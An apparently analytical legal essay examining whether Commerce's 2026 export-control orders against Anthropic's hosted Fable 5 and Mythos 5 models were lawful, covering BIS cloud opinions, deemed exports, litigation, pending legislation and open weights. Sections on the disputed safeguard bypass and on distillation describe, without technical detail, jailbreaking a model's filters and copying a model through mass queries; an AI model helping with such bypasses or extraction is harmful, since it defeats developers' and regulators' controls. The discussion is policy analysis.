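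Both authorities also require something Commerce can control. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but in a sense unrelated to AI.

The main sentence of the first letter concerns exports of the models and does not mention access. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce applied it to sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. A customer in Lyon who types a question into a website does not obviously cause any of these. Anthropic still took the order to cover all foreign use, and it had little reason to test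 a narrower interpretation because violations could bring criminal penalties.

The second letter left little doubt that Commerce was treating use of the model as an export of it, although earlier BIS opinions had suggested that using cloud software was not an export. Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough to "permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and he gave that permission by lifting the licence requirement for exports.

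### Commerce's best case for restricting every foreign user

Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning in June, so the best case for the order comes mainly from outside lawyers and commentators. It starts from the premise that answers are hard to sort in advance. A model's answer cannot be inspected before export the way a crate can, because it does not exist until somebody asks for it. The company has to rely on filters, which sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any developer at present.

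If dangerous answers will sometimes get through, the cautious course is to stop access and settle the technical argument afterwards. An export lawyer finds this persuasive in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives a reason to act quickly, which is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Customers lose some weeks of work if a suspension turns out to be a mistake, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

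But every public model has imperfect filters, so this reasoning alone would justify suspending all of them. Anthropic likewise objected that the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". To single out Fable 5, Commerce needed evidence that a failure of that model's filters would be worse than a failure of another model's.

Commerce can also argue that the company doesn't know who its users are. Export rules can treat a Canadian and a Russian differently because the exporter normally knows which of them is the customer. A company that cannot tell them apart has a weak case for asking that they be treated differently. But an order against all foreign nationals has the same problem, because the company must know which users are foreign to obey it. Americans lost access too because the company could not tell them from foreigners. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that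 Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic had that data, Commerce could write a narrower order next time, but users would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

Distillation is Commerce's most direct answer to the objection that a user never receives the model. A foreign laboratory could open thousands of accounts, send a model several million questions, and train its own model to imitate the replies. The laboratory would never see the original weights, and its own model's weights would be different, but it might still acquire much of the original's skill at whatever the questions covered. If export controls exist to keep a capability away from an adversary, acquiring it this way would defeat that purpose as surely as smuggling out the weights.

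Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. Hoefer mentions reporting that Commerce acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The reporting relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which weakens the legal argument that the possibility of distillation makes access to a model an export. Harvard Law Review points out that a determined engineer can recover source code from a compiled program, though slowly and with difficulty. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access a release of the model. The comparison is imperfect because sending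 a compiled program abroad is still an export, but in that case the program itself leaves the country, while a foreign user of Fable 5 receives only answers.

The argument also does not establish all that Commerce needed to show. Copying a model takes a great many questions, and a law firm in Montreal that asks forty a day is not copying it. No one can say which of several million answers completed the transfer, so the moment of release cannot be identified. Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use, investigate suspicious accounts, or require licences for very large foreign customers. It would justify excluding everyone else only if the company could not detect copying. Anthropic had taken some precautions. *Behold Mythos!*, a launch report from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Fable 5 did not respond to prompts related to distillation. A laboratory that spread ordinary-looking questions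 over many accounts might still have got past that block.

### The dispute over the bypass

As Rozenshtein argues, the case for banning all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. The two sides gave very different accounts of whether they did.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the bypass. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and turned to export controls only as a last resort. Anthropic argued during the calls that other available models could do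 the same things, but Fortune (2026) reports that officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Kessler later denied that the order was a reaction to a phone call. He told Congress that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that made such assessments.

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them, it said, had found a universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the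 government had approved the release.

Anthropic published more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. The company described all of this as routine defensive work.

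Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison. If the results are right, the bypass gave a foreign user nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer.

Officials could accept all of that and still worry. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Even a minor bypass might be a sign that the filters were weak. Anthropic replies that there are different kinds of bypass, and that this one unlocked a single borderline behaviour, which the filters blocked only as a margin of safety, and did not show anyone how to reach the dangerous abilities. Whether one narrow failure makes a serious one more likely is a technical question, and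 the public record does not contain the government's answer.

Hoefer relates the dispute to two ways of deciding which models to control. A regulator can ask how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do, or can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer expects agencies to gradually adopt the second because it is easier to administer, since officials can examine one model without keeping track of all the others.

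Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic for other reasons. In separate litigation over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, while a narrower case was still pending in the appeals court in Washington (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*).

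### A broad reading and a narrow one

The letters support two readings of what Commerce was doing. On the broad reading, any foreign person's use of an American model is an export of that model. Mayer Brown warns that both customer services and internal work by foreign engineers could then require licences. Most of these activities probably would not, because most exports do not need a licence. The French user who asks about recipes, tax forms and Python would receive an export when she opened her account, but she could keep using the model as before unless Commerce restricted it. Commerce would, however, gain the power to cut off foreign users of any American model by letter, and the EAR's rules on forbidden end users would apply to every account.

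On the narrow reading, Commerce was concerned only with offensive cyber answers and restricted the two models because it did not trust the filters. Anthropic could still offer all its other models to foreigners, which would be strange if foreign access itself were the problem. The end of the dispute also supports this reading. Anthropic did not move the weights between 12 June and 1 July, yet Fable 5 went back to users around the world. The range of questions it would answer had changed, as had Anthropic's promises to the government, but a better filter would not have solved the problem if the harm lay in foreign use itself.

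The narrow reading therefore explains Commerce's purpose better, but the broad reading fits its legal theory better. Commerce could have required a licence only for answers that supply working attack tools. Instead it required one for the models themselves, covering every foreign person and every use. In the third letter it reserved the right to reimpose that requirement, which makes sense only if it still believed it had the power to do so.

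This view stretches the terms of the EAR, which define technology as information. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that with a hosted model, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." A model's ability to answer questions about software flaws is valuable, and perhaps dangerous, but it gives the user no information until the model answers one.

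Developers could at least learn from a published rule which abilities concern the government. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, once it has set technical thresholds. Developers could then test a model against those thresholds before release. BIS would still have to show that a foreign customer who uses a covered model over the internet receives an export.

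### Commerce's position after the withdrawal

The June letters soon affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked for the staggered release while it evaluated security concerns. The four House members had asked Lutnick whether he had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers. Rozenshtein noted reports in mid-June that the government had no such plans.

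Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

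A committee member asked what would happen if the next developer declined to volunteer. Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread. A developer that declines may therefore receive its own is-informed letter, and would then have to comply or argue in court that foreign access to its model is not an export.

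## The view that using a model remotely exports nothing

In court, a developer would first argue that someone in Lyon who uses a model on a server in Virginia receives text, while the model stays in Virginia. The developer has sold her a service, and the EAR mostly regulate items. Cloud computing companies asked BIS about this long before AI developers needed an answer, and BIS largely agreed with them in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

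### The cloud computing opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its views in advisory opinions, letters in which it explains to one company how the regulations apply to the facts that company has described. In the first, BIS (2009) replied to a company that asked about renting out computing power. Customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's machines over the internet, and the provider could not see what they were running.

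The company first asked whether the EAR covered the service. BIS said no, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The answer would change if the provider sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals or advice on using the system. The company also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality, and BIS again said no. But in June 2026 Commerce gave Anthropic an order that it could not obey without knowing its customers' nationality.

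BIS also decided that the provider does not export the results of a customer's computation. A foreign customer who takes the results home gets the main benefit of the transaction, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But the customer cannot be the exporter either, because the EAR's definition requires a person in the United States. BIS named nobody else, so controlled results could apparently leave the country without an exporter.

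BIS attached limits to this view. Section 744.6, which restricts Americans' support for weapons programmes, still applied to a provider that knew its service would directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons, and Treasury's sanctions might also require a licence. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", but Treasury imposes those under a different statute, so they do not show that Commerce can do the same.

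The opinion also shows that BIS could write a rule restricting remote use when it wanted to. One licence exception let companies export certain computers only if nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to pooled machines if nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

In 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled files that customers have stored on its servers. According to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), BIS reasoned that the provider was not an exporter and so made no deemed export when such an employee screened "user-generated technology". Clif Burns, who wrote the post, objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed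 export, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. His objection has merit, since the definition of release depends on what the foreign person learns.

The 2011 opinion left open whether the customer who stored the files had broken the rules. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that both early opinions put the burden of compliance on users of cloud services and covered only a few situations. An AI developer could rely on the second opinion if a customer pasted a controlled drawing into a prompt and a Canadian engineer saw it in the logs. The opinion would not help with the model's reply, which the customer did not write, or with the weights, which belong to the developer.

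The third opinion covers the case closest to a hosted model. A company asked whether the 2009 opinion applied to "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it, and whether certain foreign governments would need a licence to use restricted encryption software this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software", and so no basis for requiring a licence even for those governments. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of Adobe Photoshop, which a foreign customer can use on an American server as if it were installed on their own computer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the opinion helped the online software industry grow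 quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer interaction as a potential export.

If a foreign ministry can use restricted encryption software on an American server without receiving an export of it, then a lawyer in Lyon who asks Fable 5 a question presumably doesn't receive an export of the model either. But BIS added in the same paragraph that "there may be export of technology in this context", without giving an example.

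These opinions are useful evidence of how BIS understood its rules, but they do not bind it in every later case. Latham & Watkins describe them as specific to their facts and never intended as a full set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts may lead to different obligations. BIS could also change its interpretation, but it would need to explain how the statute and the regulations support the new one. The June letter to Anthropic contained no such explanation.

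### Potential access and compiled programs

The opinions mainly address the claim that a model leaves the country when someone abroad uses it. If the user is a Brazilian student in Texas, an export can occur without anything crossing a border, but Commerce must show that the company released technology or source code to her.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined "release" in a 2016 rule. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. A release happens when somebody reveals the technology to a foreign person. Three commenters on the proposed rule worried that the text did not make this explicit enough. BIS replied that its intent was clear and left the wording alone, so a developer would have to rely on the word "reveals" in the regulation and on the official explanation of it.

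The State Department took the same position on technical data that September. Steptoe called this a notable change, because the department had long treated a foreign person's theoretical access to ITAR data as an export.

BIS also confirmed in 2016 that the EAR do not control services "as such". It named two exceptions, section 744.6 and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. BIS's position contains nearly all of the service view. The ITAR, however, do control defence services. If a foreign customer had used the model to repair a missile, a company that told Commerce it was only selling assistance would be conceding part of the State Department's case.

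The developer can also argue from the exclusion of object code from the deemed-export rule. Giving a foreign colleague a copy of a compiled program is not a deemed export. A foreign student who only uses the program through a website receives less than that, so it would be odd to treat the student's use as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

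The exclusion does not cover a program that a company sends abroad, and it may not cover weights. A company that gives a foreign engineer a copy of the weights has a much weaker case that it has exported nothing than one that gives a foreign customer a password to a chat service.

Under section 734.15(b) of the 2016 rule, a person who uses a password to take technology out of a database, or who hacks into it, causes the release. BIS explained that the unwitting victim of a hack is not responsible for the theft. A developer might compare a jailbreak to a hack and say that the user who defeated the filters caused the release. The comparison is fair for a determined attacker, but it works badly when the model answers a plain question, and the Law Reform Institute's testers asked only plain questions.

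### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, put part of the service view before a federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to set aside the June order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

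According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond three statutes:

- the Export Control Reform Act, on which Commerce relied;
- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many sanctions, under which Legion also argued that the models were protected "informational materials";
- the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

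The first claim was directly about access. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argues that neither the Export Control Reform Act nor the EAR's definition of an export easily supports treating cloud access as a release. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a related argument that no current export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models.

The argument about classification was probably the weaker of the two, because Commerce had relied on an end-use rule, and those rules also cover unlisted items. The cloud opinions gave Legion a better argument, because Commerce can restrict an unlisted item only if somebody is exporting it. The procedural claim was difficult because section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on judicial review. Legion could still argue that Commerce had exceeded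 its powers under the export statute, but a court might have been less willing to review whether the agency had acted reasonably.

The case ended without a ruling, and Commerce never had to defend its theory before a judge. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement and Anthropic restored foreign access, which ended Legion's immediate loss, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported the dismissal on 31 July. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

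### The Remote Access Security Act

By then, Congress had been working on remote access for almost two years, because American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI processors but generally let them rent the same processors over the internet. In September 2024, the House passed a bill to close this gap, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

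The act would let BIS require licences for remote access. According to Latham & Watkins, it would add remote access to the activities the President may control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS would then have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a licence.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a much narrower companion bill in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the two bills.

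| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Access to what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Rented computing infrastructure |
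| Use of a hosted AI model | Apparently covered | Not covered |

Under the House text, the Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. If the Secretary made that finding about Fable 5, the customer in Lyon could need a licence to log in, even though she would never receive a copy of the model. The only AI models the Senate text mentions are those that a foreign customer trains on rented chips. Its examples include models that could help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A Chinese company that rented a thousand processors to build such a model could need a licence, but it could ask an American chatbot for help without one.

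IAPS wants the Senate to widen its definition to include managed services for training models, since a company can train a model without renting bare machines. It is more cautious about including finished software. It sees a risk that a broad law could give the executive sweeping power over ordinary online services. It also sees a chance to define that power properly and make the executive rely less on authorities that do not fit AI models.

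Supporters of the service view can cite the bill. If using an item remotely were already an export, Congress would probably not need to add remote access as a separate category. McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train models on American chips remotely. But he was talking about chips, and legislators sometimes pass laws to clarify existing law. A bill that has not become law is also weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

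The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 17 November) that it had passed the House and that senators were considering several other proposals on chips.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect immediately on 19 November, while the public could still comment. It deals with overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

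Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to serve such companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is in one of the listed places.

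Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants to buy two thousand processors and rent most of them to a Chinese AI laboratory. The seller now needs a licence to ship them for that purpose. If the operator already has the processors and later changes its customers, a transfer within Malaysia for the new use can also require a licence. Neither requirement treats the laboratory's login as an export.

One provision comes closer to regulating the service itself. Data centres that already served these companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

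The rule does not require a licence for a foreign person to use an American model, and it applies regardless of what the model's answers contain. It may affect some very large customers indirectly. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, which suggests that the rule can cover running finished models as well as training new ones. A Chinese company that used an American model on a huge scale through a data centre in Malaysia might therefore raise a question under the rule about the amount of computing power involved.

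BIS also used the rule to remove the Biden-era classification for model weights from the regulations, eighteen months after announcing its rescission. The classification covered certain weights, so even before its removal it gave Commerce little support for restricting people who only used a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states the aim of stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Five months after the Anthropic letters, BIS pursued that aim mainly by licensing hardware. This is consistent with the older view that remote use is not itself an export. It may also be a practical choice, because officials can count chips more easily than they can track how people use them.

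### Software that stays and information that leaves

The service view is incomplete, as BIS recognized in 2014 when it wrote that a cloud service might export technology even though it exported no software. The opinions cover access to a program or a machine. They do not cover whether the information in an answer is controlled, or whether the company has released it.

This hardly matters with Photoshop, because a foreign customer who uploads a photograph gets the same photograph back with the colours corrected. In the storefront opinion, BIS likewise described a user who sends in data and receives "its processed data" in return. But an engineer who asks a model how to make a listed turbine blade receives a method. If the method is controlled and she did not already know it, she has received controlled technology even though the software stayed in Virginia.

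A defender of the service view could reply that a model's answer results from using the provider's computers, and that BIS decided in the 2009 opinion that a provider does not export data "resulting from use of the computational capacity". But BIS was considering a company that rented out computers for processing customers' data and could not see what the customers were running. An AI developer trains the model, and so supplies much of the substance of its answers as well as the computing power. It also decides what the model should refuse and often monitors conversations.

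The 2016 rule also both helps and hurts the developer. It helps because an account gives a foreign user only potential access to whatever the model might write. But once the model writes something, the user has actual access to it. In the same rule, BIS added written exchanges to the definition of release, and a typed answer easily fits that wording.

The service view is therefore a good answer to the theory that Commerce used in June, but not to the Law Reform Institute's argument. Opening an account exports nothing to the French customer, but if even one of the two thousand replies she receives contains controlled technology, that reply can still be an export.

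Some exchanges fall between the photograph and the turbine method. Suppose a foundry in Brazil uploads years of its own casting records, and the model finds a pattern in them that leads to better settings. In a sense, the discovery came from Brazil too. A provider that had only rented the foundry a computer and a statistics program could rely on the cloud opinions with some confidence. But if the model also drew on metallurgy it had learned in training, someone would have to decide how much of the result was the foundry's own data being returned to it, and BIS has published no test for that.

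The difference also affects what a company must know about its users. BIS told the cloud provider in 2009 that it need not ask about users' nationality, because the service was outside the EAR. A developer can rely on that advice when it opens an account, but not safely when its model is about to send controlled settings to a student in Texas, because whether the reply needs a licence depends on the student's citizenship.

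## When published information and open weights fall outside the rules

The student's citizenship does not matter if somebody has already published the settings. The EAR do not cover published technology, so a developer can send it without knowing who will receive it. This gives developers a defence for much of what their models write, because their training data include a lot of text that anyone can read online. The Law Reform Institute accepts in Just Security that many answers repeat public information and qualify for the exclusions.

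### Answers that repeat public information

The EAR's exclusion for published information applies however detailed or useful the information is. If an open journal has published a complete method for making a listed turbine blade, a model may give that method to a reader in Brazil, even if the blade far exceeds the listed figure. The model may also rephrase the method, just as a lecturer may explain the article to a foreign student in plainer language without exporting controlled technology. The exceptions for some encryption software and gun files still apply, as does the rule against knowingly supporting weapons programmes.

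The Institute explains that the exclusions exist because controls on widely available information would be futile and would obstruct research and public debate. If an American model refused to explain the journal article, the reader in Brazil could look it up.

But the defence applies to each reply separately. If 1,999 of the French customer's two thousand answers repeat public information, the defence still doesn't cover the other one. The company may also have to show where the information was published. If the model searched the web, a link to the page it used provides some evidence, but if it answered from its weights alone, someone has to look for a source afterwards.

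### Public facts in a new combination

The Institute's main objection is that a model can combine public facts in ways nobody has before. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called such models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database".

Suppose a journal article describes one step in casting a blade, an old patent describes another, and a conference paper describes a coating. A user in Brazil asks how to make a better blade, and the model summarises all three documents. The summary saves the user a week of research, but all the information was already public.

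The model might add that the three steps work together on one particular alloy if the foundry does them in a certain order. No publication mentions this. If the combination takes the blade past the listed figure, the advice to combine the steps is arguably the part "peculiarly responsible" for the result. The model might also calculate a setting that appears in none of the documents, which would be new information on any reading.

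Technology counts as published under the EAR only if someone has made it available to the public. A developer therefore cannot defend a model's answer by arguing that a competent metallurgist would have drawn the same conclusions from the same documents. Likewise, an engineer in Ohio who develops a listed process entirely from published papers and emails it to Munich has exported technology.

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not. Neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains a similar provision, so a developer could argue that public facts stay public however a model arranges them. This argument is persuasive for the summary of three documents, but it hardly applies to the calculated setting, which is not a compilation of public facts.

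The objection is sound, then, but it applies only to answers that add something new, and those are hard to identify. An investigator would have to search everything ever published, including old journals in Russian and Japanese, to prove that a setting is new, while the company needs to find only one source to prove that it is public.

### A reply to one person

As the Institute points out, each of a model's replies goes to one recipient, so its answers are not all published merely because anyone can open an account and ask. A developer therefore can't use that argument to avoid the search.

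Public information stays outside the controls even when it is shared privately. A librarian, for example, needs no licence to photocopy a published article for one foreign visitor. The privacy of a model's answer does matter when the model produces something for the first time.

A developer would have difficulty showing that a model's answer was published merely because other customers could have asked for it. Suppose only the foundry in Brazil asked for the new blade setting, though ten thousand customers could have. The developer could compare the setting to a library book, which is available even to people who never borrow it. But the book exists before anyone asks for it and is the same for every reader, while the model's reply depends on the question, on the failed castings the user described, and partly on chance. Developers also rely on BIS's view that potential access to technology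 is not a release, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that potential access is enough to publish it.

If the user then posts the conversation on an open website, the setting becomes published under the EAR, and the model can repeat it to anyone. The posting does not excuse the original reply, which came earlier. In theory the company could avoid the problem by posting the setting just before the model replied, but that would spread the information much further than the reply would.

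### The ITAR's shorter list

Suppose a retired mechanic describes on his own website how to repair a fighter's landing gear, and a model later gives the procedure to a user in Canada. The ITAR govern this procedure, and their eight routes to the public domain do not mention websites, although posting it online would count as publication under the EAR. The same procedure would be in the public domain if it appeared in a book on sale at a newsstand. A model's weights do not record whether a passage came from a book or a website, so the developer may not know which source it is relying on.

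If "available at a public library" covered every website that people can read on a library's computers, almost everything online would qualify, and the rest of the list would have little purpose. The Institute's objection is therefore strongest for military information that exists only online, and it has no force when the information is also in a library book that reached the public lawfully.

### Whether ITAR information needs permission to become public

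The State Department and its critics disagree about whether an author needs the government's permission to publish technical data. Only one of the eight routes into the public domain, public release "in any form", mentions approval. Critics infer that the other seven don't require it, so the contents of a book sold in shops are in the public domain even if the author never asked for permission. The history of the rules gives them some support. In 1984, after people raised concerns about free speech, State removed a footnote in the ITAR that had made authors responsible for getting approval before they published technical data.

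The State Department argues that information is still technical data until it is published, and that publishing it discloses it to foreign readers. On this view, the author needs authorisation to publish, and publishing without it does not take the information outside the rules.

In June 2015 State proposed to write this view into the ITAR. A company that made files for 3D-printed guns had sued it over the question a month earlier. The proposal would have widened the public domain by adding open websites to the list. But it would have excluded anything made public without authorisation from State, the Defense Department's security review office or another official with the power to give it. It would also have prohibited spreading technical data while knowing that someone had released it without permission. State described the approval requirement as a clearer statement of an existing rule.

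Gun-rights groups and universities were among those who objected. In June 2016 the State Department adopted other definitions from the same proposal, including those of "export" and "release", but left the definition of "public domain" for a later rule. It moved that definition to section 120.34 in 2022 and kept the old list.

Critics can argue that State would not have proposed the requirement if the ITAR already contained it. State can reply that it called the change a clarification at the time, and that postponing a clarification does not change the law. Neither argument is strong, and the ITAR's text is still as unclear as it was in 2015.

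If State is right, the landing-gear procedure is still technical data even if a thousand websites have copied it, and a model needs authorisation each time it gives the procedure to a foreign user. The 2015 proposal would have made spreading such material an offence only when done knowingly, and a developer that trains on billions of pages will seldom have that knowledge. The rules in force lack that provision, and the Institute points out that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company's ignorance would not necessarily protect it.

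### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that posts its weights lets users produce all these answers on their own machines. Under the EAR, the weights file is easier to deal with than the answers. The exclusion covers both published software and published technology, so it hardly matters which of the two the weights are. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives this exclusion as the reason BIS's 2025 control on weights did not apply to open models.

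The developer must post the weights "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". A licence that forbids military use still lets people pass the file on, but one that forbids passing it on would probably fail this test. A download page where the company approves each applicant might also fail, since the public could not get the weights without the company's consent.

The better reading is that the first posting of a model's weights itself takes them outside the regulations, though this is less obvious. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as an export, and posting weights does that. But posting also makes the weights public, and the EAR have no general requirement to get approval before publishing.

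The timing of publication could still matter. If a developer in California copies its weights to a server in Paris on Monday and opens the download page on Tuesday, it has sent an unpublished file abroad. It could argue that the weights should be treated like a manuscript, which counts as published under the EAR once the author submits it to a journal in the hope of publication. For now the question is mostly theoretical, because no list entry covers general-purpose weights and most unlisted items can go to Paris without a licence.

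BIS's best opportunity to intervene is also before publication. Unposted American weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter requiring a licence to release them. Such a letter would not apply to weights that were already public. Blocking publication in advance raises free-speech questions that an order about a hosted model does not raise in the same way.

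Under the ITAR, posting weights is riskier. The weights of a model trained to recognise targets for a missile may be software directly related to a defence article, and therefore technical data. Posting them on a website does not clearly put them in the public domain. A general model is harder to classify. If it has memorised a controlled manual, someone who downloads the weights may be able to extract the text. A developer could argue that the weights have revealed nothing until someone does so. That argument works better for remote access than for a download, because a download sends the file itself out of the country, and an export by transmission does not need a separate release.

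### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written one rule specifically for model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it created classification 4E091, which covered the closed weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations). BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of ability because models trained with more of it tend to perform better.

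The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 partners, including Japan and Germany, and refused the rest. Companies based in those places could also use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered foreign-made closed weights if the developer had trained them on chips that came under US rules.

BIS concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can use the model without its developer's safeguards and copy it indefinitely. Without the weights, an adversary would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model. The rule placed no new restrictions on people who used a model through an application or a programming interface. In January 2025, BIS therefore expected foreigners to keep using the most advanced American models remotely. Seventeen months later, Commerce forbade them to use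 two of those models.

The rule exempted published weights for practical reasons. BIS knew of no open model that had reached the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks of letting developers publish without a licence.

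Those words suggest that BIS thought it could require a licence to publish weights but chose not to. ArentFox Schiff instead explains the exemption as a result of the general rule that published technology is not subject to the EAR. If that is right, BIS would have to change the definition of "published" before it could control open weights, as it did for some gun files.

The exemption also covered modified models. A company could fine-tune an open model (train it further) and keep the new weights private without bringing them under 4E091. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. For example, if matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could add up to 5 × 10^25.

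The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. BIS did not limit this comparison to American models. If a Chinese laboratory had published a more capable open model than any before it, American companies could have exported closed weights up to the same level without a licence under 4E091.

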